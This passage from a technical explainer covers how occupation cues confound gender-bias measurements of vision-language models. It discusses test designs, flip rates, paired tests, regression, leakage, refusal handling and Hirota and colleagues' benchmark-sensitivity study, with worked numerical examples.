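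The prompts always named the profession, so the effect of the word also cannot be separated from that of the picture. And models may assign robots a gender by default, for example if their training data mostly describes robots as "he".

Xiao and colleagues used a less drastic method, turning everything inside each worker's outline grey so that only the question indicated the person's gender. This keeps the workplace realistic, but the outline can still show long hair or a skirt. Because the person is hidden, the test can measure a model's guesses but not its accuracy.

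### Balancing real photographs

Selecting real photographs avoids the faults of image generators. If each group appears equally often in each job, as in VisoGender, different mixes of jobs cannot explain a gap between men and women the way they did with the masked firefighters. The model can still use the job as a cue, so evaluators also need to compare people who fit the stereotype for their job with people who do not.

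VisoGender averages only 30 photographs per job, or 15 of each gender. One wrong answer therefore changes the accuracy for women in a typical job by almost 7 percentage points, which makes results for individual jobs unreliable.

Even when the groups are balanced within each job, their photographs may differ in other ways. A search for "male nurse" may return posed portraits in which the man's face is unusually clear, while a search for "nurse" returns women at work in masks. The evaluator should match the photographs on face size, pose and how much of the person is visible, as well as on the job.

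### Scenes with an unexpected person

Abdollahi and colleagues used DALL-E 3 to create about 5,500 pictures for their Gender-Activity Binding dataset because real photographs of some scenes that contradict stereotypes are scarce. The pictures fall into four groups, based on whether the person performing the activity has the expected or unexpected gender and whether that person is alone or with someone of the other gender. Automatic filters removed pictures without a visible face, and people then removed those that looked unnatural or showed the wrong activity.

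Each model had to choose between two captions, such as one in which a woman repairs a device while a man is present and one with the roles reversed. To answer correctly, it had to identify who was doing the work, not just recognise that the picture contained a man and a woman. On stereotypical activities, the 12 models averaged more than 60 percent accuracy when the expected person did the work and less than 50 percent when the unexpected person did, a drop of about 13 points. With only one person in the picture, they averaged about 80 percent in both cases.

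The models usually identified women who were repairing things correctly. When a picture showed two people, they had more trouble working out who was doing the repairs and tended to credit the man. An evaluator would have missed this problem using only pictures of one person, and might have mistaken it for a failure to recognise gender using only pictures of two. However, the pictures were not matched pairs, and the activities included hobbies and everyday tasks as well as work.

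When the researchers reversed the task by giving the models one caption and two pictures, accuracy was close to 50 percent regardless of who was doing the job. That version of the test is of little use for studying stereotypes, because the models could hardly do the task.

### A full protocol

Barlas and colleagues came closest to a complete test, with the same people on every background, portraits without a background and backgrounds without people. A fuller version for current models could work as follows:

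1. Choose people whose gender and race are known from self-reports, or from raters who saw only their faces. Include clear, distant and partly hidden views, because the job should matter most when the person is hard to see.
2. Choose jobs with different shares of women. For race, include jobs in which a particular group is unusually common, such as Asian workers among software developers. Make at least three versions of each job, with different rooms and colours.
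3. Show every person in every version of every job. With 60 people, ten jobs and three versions, this makes 1,800 pictures.
4. For the neutral condition, put the same people in everyday clothes and settings, using the same editing method. Three versions add 180 pictures.
5. For the cue-only condition, show each uniform and workplace without a person, or with someone whose gender and race are hidden.
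6. Add blank pictures in several colours to find out what the model answers when it can see neither a person nor a job.
7. Ask each question with the profession word, with "person" in its place and with a control edit. Use both a forced choice and a version that allows "cannot tell", and vary the order of the options.
8. Repeat some identical questions to see how often the answer changes by chance, and count refusals separately. When Chen and colleagues asked models to choose between two people, they had to discard 19 percent of the comparisons, mostly because the models refused to answer.

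Human raters then need to check that the direct evidence survived the editing. They should see only the face, since a uniform could influence their judgement, and record the person's perceived gender and race, along with how certain they are of each. Suppose 95 percent of raters see a woman in the original portrait, but only 70 percent do after an editor has given her a hard hat. The edit has changed her face as well as her job, so the picture can't be used to measure the effect of the hat alone. When the person is partly hidden, raters don't need to be certain, but they should be about equally uncertain for every job.

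A second group of raters should see the uniform or workplace without the person and name the job. In Barlas and colleagues' study, 26 of 400 answers about the setting were completely wrong, including one that identified the garage as a zoo. If people cannot recognise the job, a model's failure to react to it is only weak evidence that occupation doesn't affect the model's classifications.

When a picture fails either check, the evaluator should remake it or remove it along with the matching pictures of everyone else in that version of the job. Removing only the failures might leave fewer male nurses than female ones, which would bring back the link between job and gender.

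## How is the effect of occupation calculated?

The effect of occupation is the difference in a model's answers when the job changes and the person stays the same. Evaluators can express it as a change in probability, a share of changed answers or a gap in accuracy, and the same model can show a large effect on one measure and a small effect on another.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of nurses and mechanics, 750 of them women and 250 men. A model classifies each person's gender, with these results:

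| Group | Photographs | Fits the stereotype? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 675 | Yes | 98 |
| Female mechanics | 75 | No | 88 |
| Male mechanics | 125 | Yes | 98 |
| Male nurses | 125 | No | 88 |

### The mix of jobs and the congruence effect

The model correctly classifies 98 percent of people in stereotype-congruent jobs and 88 percent of people in stereotype-incongruent jobs, whatever their gender. But 90 percent of the women have congruent jobs, compared with 50 percent of the men. Pooled accuracy is therefore 97 percent for women (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 88) and 93 percent for men (0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 88). An evaluator who looked only at the pooled figures would report a 4-point gap in favour of women.

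When accuracy depends only on congruence, as it does here, the gap follows from a short formula:

gap between groups = difference in the share of congruent people × difference in accuracy between congruent and incongruent people

In this case the effect is 40 percent × 10 points, or 4 points. Balancing the test set so that half of each group have congruent jobs makes the first factor zero, so both groups score 93 percent and the gap disappears. But the model is still 10 points worse on female mechanics and male nurses.

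The 10-point difference is the congruence effect. The safest way to calculate it is within each gender, and then to take the average:

congruence effect = ½ × [(female nurses − female mechanics) + (male mechanics − male nurses)]

Each term is the accuracy on that group. Comparing all congruent photographs with all incongruent ones can give the wrong answer. For example, a different model might ignore jobs but lean towards "man", classifying 99 percent of men and 91 percent of women correctly. Because most of the congruent people in this test set are women, that model would score 92 percent on congruent photographs and 96 percent on incongruent ones, as if it worked against the stereotype. The formula correctly gives an occupation effect of zero for this model.

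The formula also cancels out how hard it is to classify people in a particular job. If mechanics' caps lowered accuracy by 5 points for everyone, one bracket would rise by 5 and the other would fall by 5. The formula cannot cancel a problem that affects only one gender, such as a cap that hides long hair.

### Why one accuracy before and after is not enough

Suppose the evaluator removes the occupation cue from every photograph, and accuracy becomes 95 percent in all four groups. Overall accuracy was 96 percent before the change, because 80 percent of the photographs were congruent. The drop is only one point, which makes the cue look unimportant.

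Accuracy fell by 3 points on congruent photographs and rose by 7 on incongruent ones. The overall change is the weighted sum of the two, 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 7 = −1, so it depends on the mix of photographs in the test set as well as on the model. With 70 percent congruent photographs, the overall change would have been zero, and with 50 percent it would have been a gain of 2 points.

Stable totals hide changes in real tests too. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of meaningless made-up words in front of text questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. Its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of up to 4.9 points, but these changes largely cancelled out. Jung and Wang found the same kind of cancellation when they added an article about the person's profession.

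### Changed answers

If the evaluator has two versions of each photograph that differ only in the occupation cue, the simplest measure is the share of answers that change:

flip rate = people whose label changes ÷ people tested

The accuracies in the example fix only the net change, so we have to invent the number of flips as well:

| Photographs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in correct answers |
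|---|---|---|---|
| 800 congruent | 30 | 6 | −24 |
| 200 incongruent | 3 | 17 | +14 |
| All 1,000 | 33 | 23 | −10 |

The flip rate is 56 in 1,000, or 5.6 percent, although total accuracy changed by only 1 percent. Removing the cue mostly lowers accuracy where the stereotype was right and mostly raises it where the stereotype was wrong, as we would expect if the model had been using the job.

Flip rates are never negative, so random variation always pushes them up. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, sent each of 9,450 requests twice to Jev, a commercial model built for automated decisions, and the top answer changed for 135 of them. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this kind of noise by asking each question repeatedly without the added words, drawing sham "before" and "after" groups from those answers, and subtracting the difference between the two groups from the measured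 difference.

### Changed probabilities

A label can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. To detect this, the evaluator needs the probability behind the answer:

change in P(woman) = average over people of [P(woman) in job A − P(woman) in job B]

The evaluator can read the probabilities that a generative VLM assigns to the option letters, as *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* did for questions about traits, skills and occupations. If the letter for "woman" has a probability of 0.54 and the letter for "man" 0.36, P(woman) is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60.

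Suppose P(woman) for one man is 0.30 in overalls and 0.45 in scrubs. The change of job raises it by 15 points, but the label is still "man". For another man it rises from 0.45 to 0.55, a smaller shift, and the label flips. The flip rate therefore depends on how many people started near the boundary between the two labels.

Counting only a model's top answers can make a mild preference look strong. Havinga asked text models who had written children's phrases that contained no sign of gender. One model, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but when it named a girl or a boy, it chose "girl" 89 percent of the time. An evaluator studying a system that acts on the top answer should report how often that answer flips. The change in probability is more sensitive and better for detecting whether the job has any influence at all.

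Xiao and colleagues used both measures for the reverse task, changing a worker's gender and recording which of two jobs the model chose. They compared probabilities for open models and final answers for GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro. Their results show that a small effect can be misleading. Changing the gender altered LLaVA-1.5-7B's probabilities by an average of only 1.9 points, but swapping the order of the two options changed its accuracy by 96 points. The model was mostly choosing by the options' order, so neither gender nor anything else in the picture could have had much effect.

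### What the job predicts without the person

Cue-only accuracy is the share of correct answers when the person is hidden and only the job is visible:

cue-only advantage = cue-only accuracy − accuracy of the best guess without the cue

In the example, a model that answers "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every mechanic gets 800 of the 1,000 photographs right, or 80 percent. Because 75 percent of the people are women, a model that always answered "woman" would get 75 percent right. Using occupation therefore adds only 5 percentage points over that baseline, compared with 30 over a coin toss.

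Plain accuracy understates how much a person's job reveals about their gender, because most of the people in the sample are women. Averaging the accuracy for women (90 percent) and men (50 percent) gives 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for a model that always gives the same answer. Evaluators should report this average alongside plain accuracy.

When a dataset has equal numbers of men and women in each job, as VisoGender does, guessing gender from the job alone is only 50 percent accurate. The evaluator should therefore compare the share of "woman" answers between jobs instead of accuracy. As with text-only tests, a large advantage from the job cue alone does not show that the model uses the job when the face is clear.

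### Paired tests

Because each person appears in both versions, the evaluator should compare each person's two results. McNemar's test does this for labels. It leaves out every photograph whose result stayed the same and compares the number that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, the two numbers should be about equal.

For all 1,000 photographs in the example, the numbers are 33 and 23. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. For the incongruent photographs alone, the numbers are 3 and 17, a difference that would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. For the congruent photographs, they are 30 and 6, which is even less likely to arise by chance. A test of the pooled results would therefore miss an effect that is clear in both groups.

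For probabilities, the evaluator can calculate each person's change, randomly reverse the sign of some of the changes many thousands of times, and count how often the average is as large as the real one. Havinga used this method on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to grant a loan. Each kind appeared in 45 versions, one for each combination of age and race, but Havinga counted the 45 as one because they share nearly all their text. Similarly, if 60 people each appear in 30 photographs, the evaluator should resample people and jobs rather than photographs, because the 1,800 photographs show only 60 people.

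### A regression for many people and jobs

With many jobs, a regression can estimate the effects together:

log-odds of "woman" = a + b × woman + c × job + d × (woman × job) + person effect + job effect

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and "job" is the share of women in the occupation. The coefficient b measures how well the model tells women from men, c measures how much a female-dominated job shifts its answers about men towards "woman", and d, the interaction, measures how much more it shifts its answers about women.

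The last two terms are random effects, which adjust separately for each person and each job. Some people look more feminine than others whatever they wear, and the colour of some uniforms may affect the answer. Without these terms, the regression would treat many pictures of one person, or of one uniform, as independent evidence.

The example has only two jobs, too few to estimate a job effect, but it shows how to read the coefficients if we set "job" to 1 for nurses and 0 for mechanics. The model answers "woman" for 98 percent of female nurses, 88 percent of female mechanics, 12 percent of male nurses and 2 percent of male mechanics. In log-odds these are 3.89, 1.99, −1.99 and −3.89. Changing the job from mechanic to nurse adds 1.90 to the log-odds for both genders, which multiplies the odds of "woman" by about 6.7, so c is 1.90 and d is zero.

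If the evaluator changes the outcome from "woman" to "correct", the same effect shifts to the interaction term. Being a nurse raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.90 for women and lowers it by 1.90 for men, so d becomes 3.80. Readers can therefore learn little from a report of "no significant interaction" unless they know which outcome the regression used.

Log-odds suit this problem because, in a model that followed Bayes' rule, changing the job would add the same amount to every person's log-odds. The probability would still change most for people who are hard to see. Multiplying the odds by 6.7 raises a probability of 1 percent to only 6 percent, but a probability of 50 percent to 87 percent.

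Regressions like this can fail when they have too many categories. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a study of bias in contrastive models, could not get a reliable fit with a separate category for every dataset and architecture, so it grouped the datasets and architectures into families. Evaluators should also avoid treating the model's guess about a person's gender as fact. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) fits separate regressions for prompts that state a gender and prompts that leave the language model to assume one, because an assumed gender depends on the text the model has just written.

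### Leakage

Before generative VLMs became common, researchers often measured bias by leakage, the extent to which a demographic category can be predicted from data that are not supposed to state it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, applied the idea to models that label objects and activities. They trained a second classifier, which they called an attacker, to predict whether a picture showed a man or a woman from its labels alone:

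dataset leakage = share of pictures whose gender the attacker predicts correctly from the true labels

model leakage = share of pictures whose gender a new attacker predicts correctly from the model's labels

A model's mistakes make its labels less informative, so comparing these two directly would be unfair. Wang and colleagues therefore changed true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model's, and measured dataset leakage again. Bias amplification is the difference:

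amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same accuracy

They tested MSCOCO, which has labels for objects, and imSitu, which has labels for activities such as cooking. The figures below are percentages, and chance is 50 because they trained and tested the attackers on equal numbers of men and women.

| Dataset | Dataset leakage | At the model's accuracy | Model leakage | Amplification |
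|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, original | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| MSCOCO, balanced | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

In the balanced versions, every label appeared about equally often with men and women. This nearly eliminated dataset leakage but did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that models use cues nobody labelled. For example, if children appear more often with women, and a model treats children as a sign of cooking, it will too often label women as cooking. All these figures are probably underestimates, since a better attacker might find more.

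Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, extended leakage to whole sentences. They replaced words such as "woman" and "he" with a blank and trained a classifier to guess the gender from the rest of the caption. In the human captions, they also blanked out words that the captioning model never used, since a richer vocabulary could make the comparison unfair. Each correct guess counts in proportion to the classifier's confidence:

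caption leakage = average of (confidence if the guess is correct, 0 if it is wrong) × 100

An unbiased set of captions scores 25, because a classifier with no useful information would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5. Amplification is the score for the model's captions minus the score for the human-written ones.

Captions from nine models trained on MSCOCO scored between 43 and 51 for gender, an amplification of 4 to 12 points over the human captions. When the classifier used a different text encoder, one model's amplification fell slightly below zero, so small values may be unreliable. The models' captions averaged 34 for skin tone and 47 for gender, but the skin tone test set had only 220 images.

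A system that Burns and colleagues designed to look at the person when choosing a gender word had the highest gender score. It named the wrong gender less often than the version without this correction (7.7 percent compared with 12.9 percent), but its amplification was higher (11.8 compared with 7.2). The correction had apparently made the rest of the caption more stereotypical, which a count of wrong gender words alone would not have shown.

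Leakage is a poor measure of whether a model uses occupation to classify gender. In the nurses and mechanics example, an attacker that knows only the jobs predicts gender with 70 percent accuracy when women and men are weighted equally. A model that named every job correctly and never classified anyone's gender would leak the same amount.

*DPA* (2024) proposes a later measure that separates the two directions. For the direction from job to gender, one attacker predicts the model's gender answers from the true job, and another predicts the true genders from the same information. The score is the difference between their results divided by the sum. In the example, using plain accuracy, the job predicts the true gender for 80.0 percent of people and the model's answer for 80.8 percent, which gives a score of only 0.005. This measures the right direction, but a 10-point congruence effect almost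 disappears in the total because the model makes so few errors.

### Refusals and "cannot tell"

All the calculations so far assume that the model answers every question. When it does not, the evaluator needs three figures:

- coverage = answers ÷ photographs
- conditional accuracy = correct answers ÷ answers
- total accuracy = correct answers ÷ photographs, which equals coverage × conditional accuracy

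Suppose the model in the example is now allowed to answer "cannot tell". It still classifies all 800 congruent people, but declines for 50 of the 200 incongruent ones, including 20 of the 24 it would have got wrong. Its conditional accuracy on incongruent people is now 146 out of 150, or 97 percent, and the congruence effect has shrunk from 10 points to less than one. Its total accuracy on them is 73 percent, which is 25 points lower than for congruent people. An evaluator who drops the refusals would conclude that the model hardly uses occupation, even though it declined to classify a quarter of the incongruent people.

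Dropping refusals can make a balanced design unbalanced, just as removing failed pictures can, so a study has to report coverage separately for each combination of group and job.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) classified the race of North Carolina voters from their names and compared the labels with the voters' own reports. Of the ten tools they compared, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy among the voters it labelled, at 89.3 percent, but it labelled only half of the voters. Pyethnicity, a conventional tool, labelled everyone and was right 78.5 percent of the time. On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate than Haiku, at 90.0 percent, so Haiku's lead came from which voters it labelled.

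It labelled 82 percent of Hispanic voters, 71 percent of Asian voters, 33 percent of White voters and 25 percent of Black voters. It was right about 67 percent of the Black voters it labelled, or 17 percent of all Black voters in the sample.

Missing labels can distort other estimates even when the labels given are correct. Pipal and colleagues divide the error into two parts:

total bias = (estimate from the model's labels − true value among the people it labelled) + (true value among the people it labelled − true value among everyone)

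The first part comes from wrong labels and the second from missing ones. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels made this difference look 6.0 years larger. Missing labels accounted for 4.4 of those years, mainly because Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters. The Black voters it refused to label were younger than average, so counting refusals and "Unknown" answers together would have hidden part of the pattern.

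The study used names rather than pictures and did not examine occupation, but the same problem would arise if a VLM declined to answer more often for some jobs than for others. An evaluator could then misjudge anything that differs between those jobs, including how often the model relies on the uniform.

Rewording the prompt to get more answers does not solve the problem. In a trial with 200 voters, one rewording raised Haiku's coverage from 50 to 82 percent but lowered its conditional accuracy from 80 to 61 percent. Two studies with different prompts can therefore report very different accuracies for the same model. Pipal and colleagues recommend comparing tools on the cases that both labelled, and also at equal coverage. They found that pyethnicity was right 94.1 percent of the time on the half of its predictions with the highest confidence.

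The full protocol asks each question both as a forced choice and with "cannot tell" allowed, which shows how the model would classify the people it otherwise declines to classify. In the example, the model declines to classify 50 people, and its forced answers are right for only 30 of them. The job is most likely to decide the answer for these people. The two formats can lead to opposite conclusions. Havinga found that clef-flash answered "girl" for 85 percent of the phrases without a sign of gender when it had to choose, but "can't tell" for all of them when that answer was allowed.

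Keeping only the confident answers does not help either. Havinga also gave the models questions about two people in which nothing indicated the right answer. When clef-flash named someone anyway, it chose the person who fitted the gender stereotype 76 percent of the time, and 85 percent of the time among answers that passed a recommended confidence threshold.

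## How does occupation distort gender-bias scores on photographs?

Occupation can distort a gender-bias score when the test photographs show men and women in different jobs and the model's answers depend on the job. Nobody seems to have measured how much jobs alone distort these scores. The closest evidence comes from *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), in which Hirota and colleagues altered objects, backgrounds, colours and lighting in photographs of people and recorded how much the models' bias scores changed.

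Gender-bias scores on photographs measure whether a model treats men and women differently when it answers a question other than their gender, such as whether the person could be a teacher. Occupation therefore distorts the scores by confounding the comparison between men and women, whether or not the model also uses occupation as a shortcut when it classifies gender.

### Four benchmarks and two scores

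Hirota and colleagues used four sets of real photographs with labels for perceived gender, leaving out pictures that showed several people.

| Benchmark | Source of the photographs | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | MSCOCO | 1,568 | 3,156 |
| FACET | Segment Anything | 7,009 | 21,776 |
| MIAP | Open Images | 1,459 | 4,501 |
| PHASE | Google Conceptual Captions | 4,031 | 6,831 |

Of the four photograph collections, FACET is the most closely tied to occupation. Gustafson and colleagues chose its photographs to cover 52 classes of people, mostly defined by a job, an art, a sport or a pastime. The other three collections are more general.

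For generative VLMs, the bias score is YGap. The model answers "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to questions about 20 personality traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations, such as "Is the person in this image selfish?"

YGap = share of "Yes" answers for men − share of "Yes" answers for women

If a model answers "Yes" for 52 percent of the men and 49 percent of the women, YGap is 3 percentage points. Some of the traits are insults, so a positive score does not mean the model describes men more favorably.

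Hirota and colleagues report a single YGap across all 81 questions for each model and benchmark, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model answers "Yes" to "carpenter" 20 points more often for men and to "nurse" 20 points more often for women, its average gap on those two questions is zero. The questions come from *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, which avoided this problem by testing each question separately.

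For contrastive models, the score is MaxSkew. The model ranks photographs by how well they match a description that mentions no gender, such as "a photo of a doctor", and the evaluator counts the men and women among the top 1,000.

MaxSkew = log(share of the more common gender ÷ 0.5)

With natural logarithms, 600 men and 400 women give a score of log(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or 0.18. Equal numbers give zero, and 1,000 people of one gender give 0.69.

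Hirota and colleagues sampled equal numbers of men and women before the ranking, but this does not balance men and women within each job. Suppose a balanced set includes 800 female nurses and 200 male nurses. A model that does not use gender and finds exactly those 1,000 people for "a photo of a nurse" performs the task perfectly, yet its MaxSkew is 0.47.

### What the surroundings reveal about gender

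Hirota and colleagues first tested whether men and women appear in different surroundings. They reduced each photograph to one kind of information and trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from it. They shrank the picture to 8 by 8 pixels to test colour, and kept only coarse brightness to test lighting. They used a list of what an automatic detector found to test objects, and blacked out the person to test the background. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, where chance is 50.

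| Benchmark | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3 | 60.9 | 56.3 | 51.0 |
| FACET | 70.6 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 49.9 |
| MIAP | 73.3 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 51.7 |
| PHASE | 81.3 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 60.1 |

Objects revealed the most about gender, but some of them were probably clothes, since the paper's example list includes a skirt and a shoe as well as a tennis racket. The object figures therefore mix the person's surroundings with direct evidence of gender. The background figures, which are much lower, are a better guide to what the setting alone reveals.

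### How unequal surroundings enter the score

Hirota and colleagues explain the distortion with a standard rule of probability. If *o* is the model's answer, *g* the person's gender and *b* the surroundings, then:

p(o | g) = Σ p(o | g, b) × p(b | g), summed over all surroundings b

The model's overall answer for men is an average of its answers for men in each setting, weighted by how often men appear there. The same is true for women, but the weights differ if women appear in different settings.

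Suppose a model is asked whether the person in a photograph can work independently, and it answers "Yes" for 60 percent of people in workshops and 40 percent of people in classrooms, regardless of gender. If 70 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women are in workshops, and the rest are in classrooms, it answers "Yes" for 54 percent of the men (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40) and 46 percent of the women (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40). YGap is 8 points, even though men and women in the same setting get "Yes" at the same rate.

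It follows that any YGap is the sum of two parts:

- difference within the same surroundings = Σ p(b | man) × [p(Yes | man, b) − p(Yes | woman, b)]
- difference from unequal surroundings = Σ p(Yes | woman, b) × [p(b | man) − p(b | woman)]

In the example, the difference within the same surroundings is zero, and the difference from unequal surroundings is 8 points. If *b* is the person's job, the same formulas separate the effect of the job mix from how the model treats men and women who do the same work. This is the probability version of the accuracy gap between nurses and mechanics.

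### Bias scores before and after the changes

In the second experiment, Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs and recalculated the scores. They blacked out 10, 20 or 30 percent of the detected objects, blurred everything except the person, shifted the hues, or changed the brightness. People shown a sample of the most heavily altered pictures still gave the original gender label at least 99.5 percent of the time.

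They tested six generative VLMs from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and five contrastive models, including three versions of CLIP. They express each change as a percentage of the original score:

Δ = 100 × |original score − new score| ÷ |original score|

Even the mildest blur changed YGap by as much as 175 percent. Changes in brightness moved it by less than 10 percent.

The original scores were very small, however, with none above 4 points in *Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025). The table shows some of the changes in YGap, in percentage points.

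| Model and benchmark | Alteration | Before | After | Change in points | Δ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Mild blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 166 |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | Strong blur | 0.65 | 1.81 | 1.16 | 178 |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | Mild blur | 3.82 | 4.92 | 1.10 | 29 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO-gender | 30% of objects masked | −3.69 | −2.52 | 1.17 | 32 |
| EAGLE, PHASE | 30% of objects masked | 3.03 | 1.85 | 1.18 | 39 |
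| EAGLE, MIAP | Strong hue shift | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, FACET | Strong brightness change | −1.70 | −1.67 | 0.03 | 2 |

Four of these changes are between 1.1 and 1.2 points, but as percentages they range from 29% to 178%. Hirota and colleagues left out original scores below half a point because they made the percentages unstable. Percentages for scores just above that limit are also unstable, though less so.

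Altering the photographs also changed the ranking of the models. Masking objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased of the five models on FACET to the second most biased. But three of the five had almost equal gaps before masking, at 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72 points, so the original order meant little. After the heaviest masking, their gaps were further apart, at 1.10, 0.63 and 0.28 points.

### Masking and blurring work in opposite directions

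In the contrastive models, masking objects lowered 59 of the 60 MaxSkew scores the study reports for that edit, and blurring the background raised 59 of the 60 reported for that one. Δ does not show this pattern because it ignores the direction of a change.

The largest increase was for the smallest CLIP model on PHASE, whose score rose from 0.180 to 0.263 with a strong blur. This is roughly the difference between 60 and 65 percent of the retrieved photographs showing one gender. (The paper gives the change as 51 percent, although these two averages differ by 46 percent.)

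If the surroundings simply added to the measured bias, hiding them should have lowered the score both times. Perhaps a blurred background gives the model less to match with the description, so it relies more on the person. In that case, the original background was hiding some of the bias. Masking may have lowered the scores partly by covering clothes, which are direct evidence of gender.

### Why a changed score is not proof of confounding

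Hirota and colleagues argue that altering a feature unrelated to gender should have little effect on the score. Their derivation assumes that the altered surroundings have, overall, the same distribution as the originals. Blurring every background breaks this assumption, because blurred backgrounds were rare in the original set.

A blur can therefore change the gap even when men and women appear in identical settings. Suppose a model answers "Yes" for 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women in every setting, and the blur makes it switch half of those answers to "Unsure". The "Yes" shares fall to 25 and 20 percent, so YGap drops 50 percent, from 10 points to 5.

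The study's results suggest that the type of alteration matters. Lighting predicts gender on PHASE slightly better than backgrounds do on MIAP (60 percent compared with 58). Yet changing the brightness on PHASE changed YGap by no more than 6 percent, while blurring the background on MIAP changed it by up to 203 percent. Across all the tests, the correlation between how well a feature predicts gender and how much altering it changes the score was 0.31 for generative VLMs and 0.54 for contrastive models.

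A stronger alteration did not always change the score more. On FACET, a mild blur changed mPLUG-Owl3's score by 63 percent, a medium blur by 7 percent and a strong blur by 53 percent.

The experiment shows that these scores depend on more than the person's gender, but it is weaker evidence about how much of a score comes from men and women appearing in different surroundings.

### What follows for occupation

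Hirota and colleagues altered objects and backgrounds, including tools and workplaces, so occupation probably contributed to the changes they found. However, they did not isolate its effect. Their masks covered randomly chosen objects, which could be a welding torch in one picture and a sofa in another. Their blur left the person untouched, including any uniform, which is one of the clearest occupation cues.

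The study that supplied the YGap questions had tried to remove occupation beforehand, because its researchers considered it the main likely confounder. They give the example of a model that rates people in suits as more skilled. If more of the men wear suits, a bias about clothing looks like a bias about gender. The researchers therefore filtered out pictures with a recognisable job and cropped the MIAP and PHASE photographs to the person. GPT-4V's decisions matched the filter's on 90 percent of a sample of nearly 6,000 pictures.

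Gender gaps remained after this filtering. The models were more likely to associate men with construction and carpentry, and women with hairdressing and nursing. Three models in the InternVL2 series showed a significant gap for more than 80 percent of the 40 occupations. Visible jobs cannot explain all of the bias that such questions measure, unless the filter missed many uniforms.

Hirota and colleagues used whole photographs, arguing that cropping removes context that models use in practice. That is a fair reason if the aim is to predict how a deployed system will behave. But their percentages therefore apply to YGap without the original safeguards, and the original results may be less sensitive to surroundings.

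FACET's job labels would allow a more direct test. An evaluator could calculate YGap separately for nurses, gardeners and every other class, then average the results with the same weights for men and women. This would remove any difference between men and women in the mix of jobs, without altering the photographs.

Gustafson and colleagues made a similar comparison for the reverse task, recognising a person's job. Among people labelled as nurses, CLIP recognised the job 12.9 points more often when the person looked stereotypically female. Among gardeners, it did so 16.4 points more often when the person looked stereotypically male. Different mixes of jobs cannot cause these gaps, although male and female gardeners may still appear with different tools. Annotators also judged jobs from appearance, and could give two labels to someone in scrubs who might be a doctor or a nurse.

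### Reporting sensitivity beside bias

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such links, because researchers cannot label and balance every feature of a photograph. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its average Δ, and suggest a way to combine the two:

β = bias × (1 + α × Δ)

Here Δ is a fraction instead of a percentage, and α sets how heavily to penalise instability. Since Δ is the change divided by the original score, the formula simplifies to the bias plus α times the change in points. This removes the inflated percentages, but the evaluator still has to choose α.

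In the paper's own example, the choice of α determines which of two models scores better. The first has a gap of 5 points and a Δ of 10 percent, and the second has a gap of 3 points and a Δ of 50 percent. The paper considers the first model "more reliably unbiased", but with α set to 1, its combined score is worse, 5.5 compared with 4.5. Its score is better only if α is greater than 2.

The judgement itself is also doubtful. A typical alteration would leave the 5-point gap between 4.5 and 5.5, and the 3-point gap between 1.5 and 4.5. The 5-point gap is more stable, but within these ranges it is never smaller than the 3-point gap.

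The combined score also doesn't distinguish between opposite findings. A model whose gap falls from 2 points to zero when the tools are masked gets the same β as one whose gap rises from 2 points to 4, although the tools may have caused all of the first model's gap and hidden half of the second's. An evaluator would learn more from the raw scores before and after each alteration. These also work for models that start near zero, such as InternVL-2.5, which went from 0.00 to 0.34 points on FACET after a strong blur.

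### Later evidence

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues reached a related conclusion by comparing datasets, and they warn against judging a model from only one. Three of the six models they tested made slightly more gender errors for one gender when captioning MSCOCO photographs, and slightly more for the other when captioning a set called Densely Captioned Images. The warning is sensible, but these reversals are weak evidence for it, because the second set had only 119 photographs of each gender and the difference there was 0.84 percentage points in all three models, which is one photograph.

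A score can also depend too little on the photographs. Sasse and colleagues tested models on PATA, a set of web photographs with flattering and offensive captions, and the models did no better with the images than without them. When the captions alone determine a score, the surroundings in the photographs can hardly distort it.

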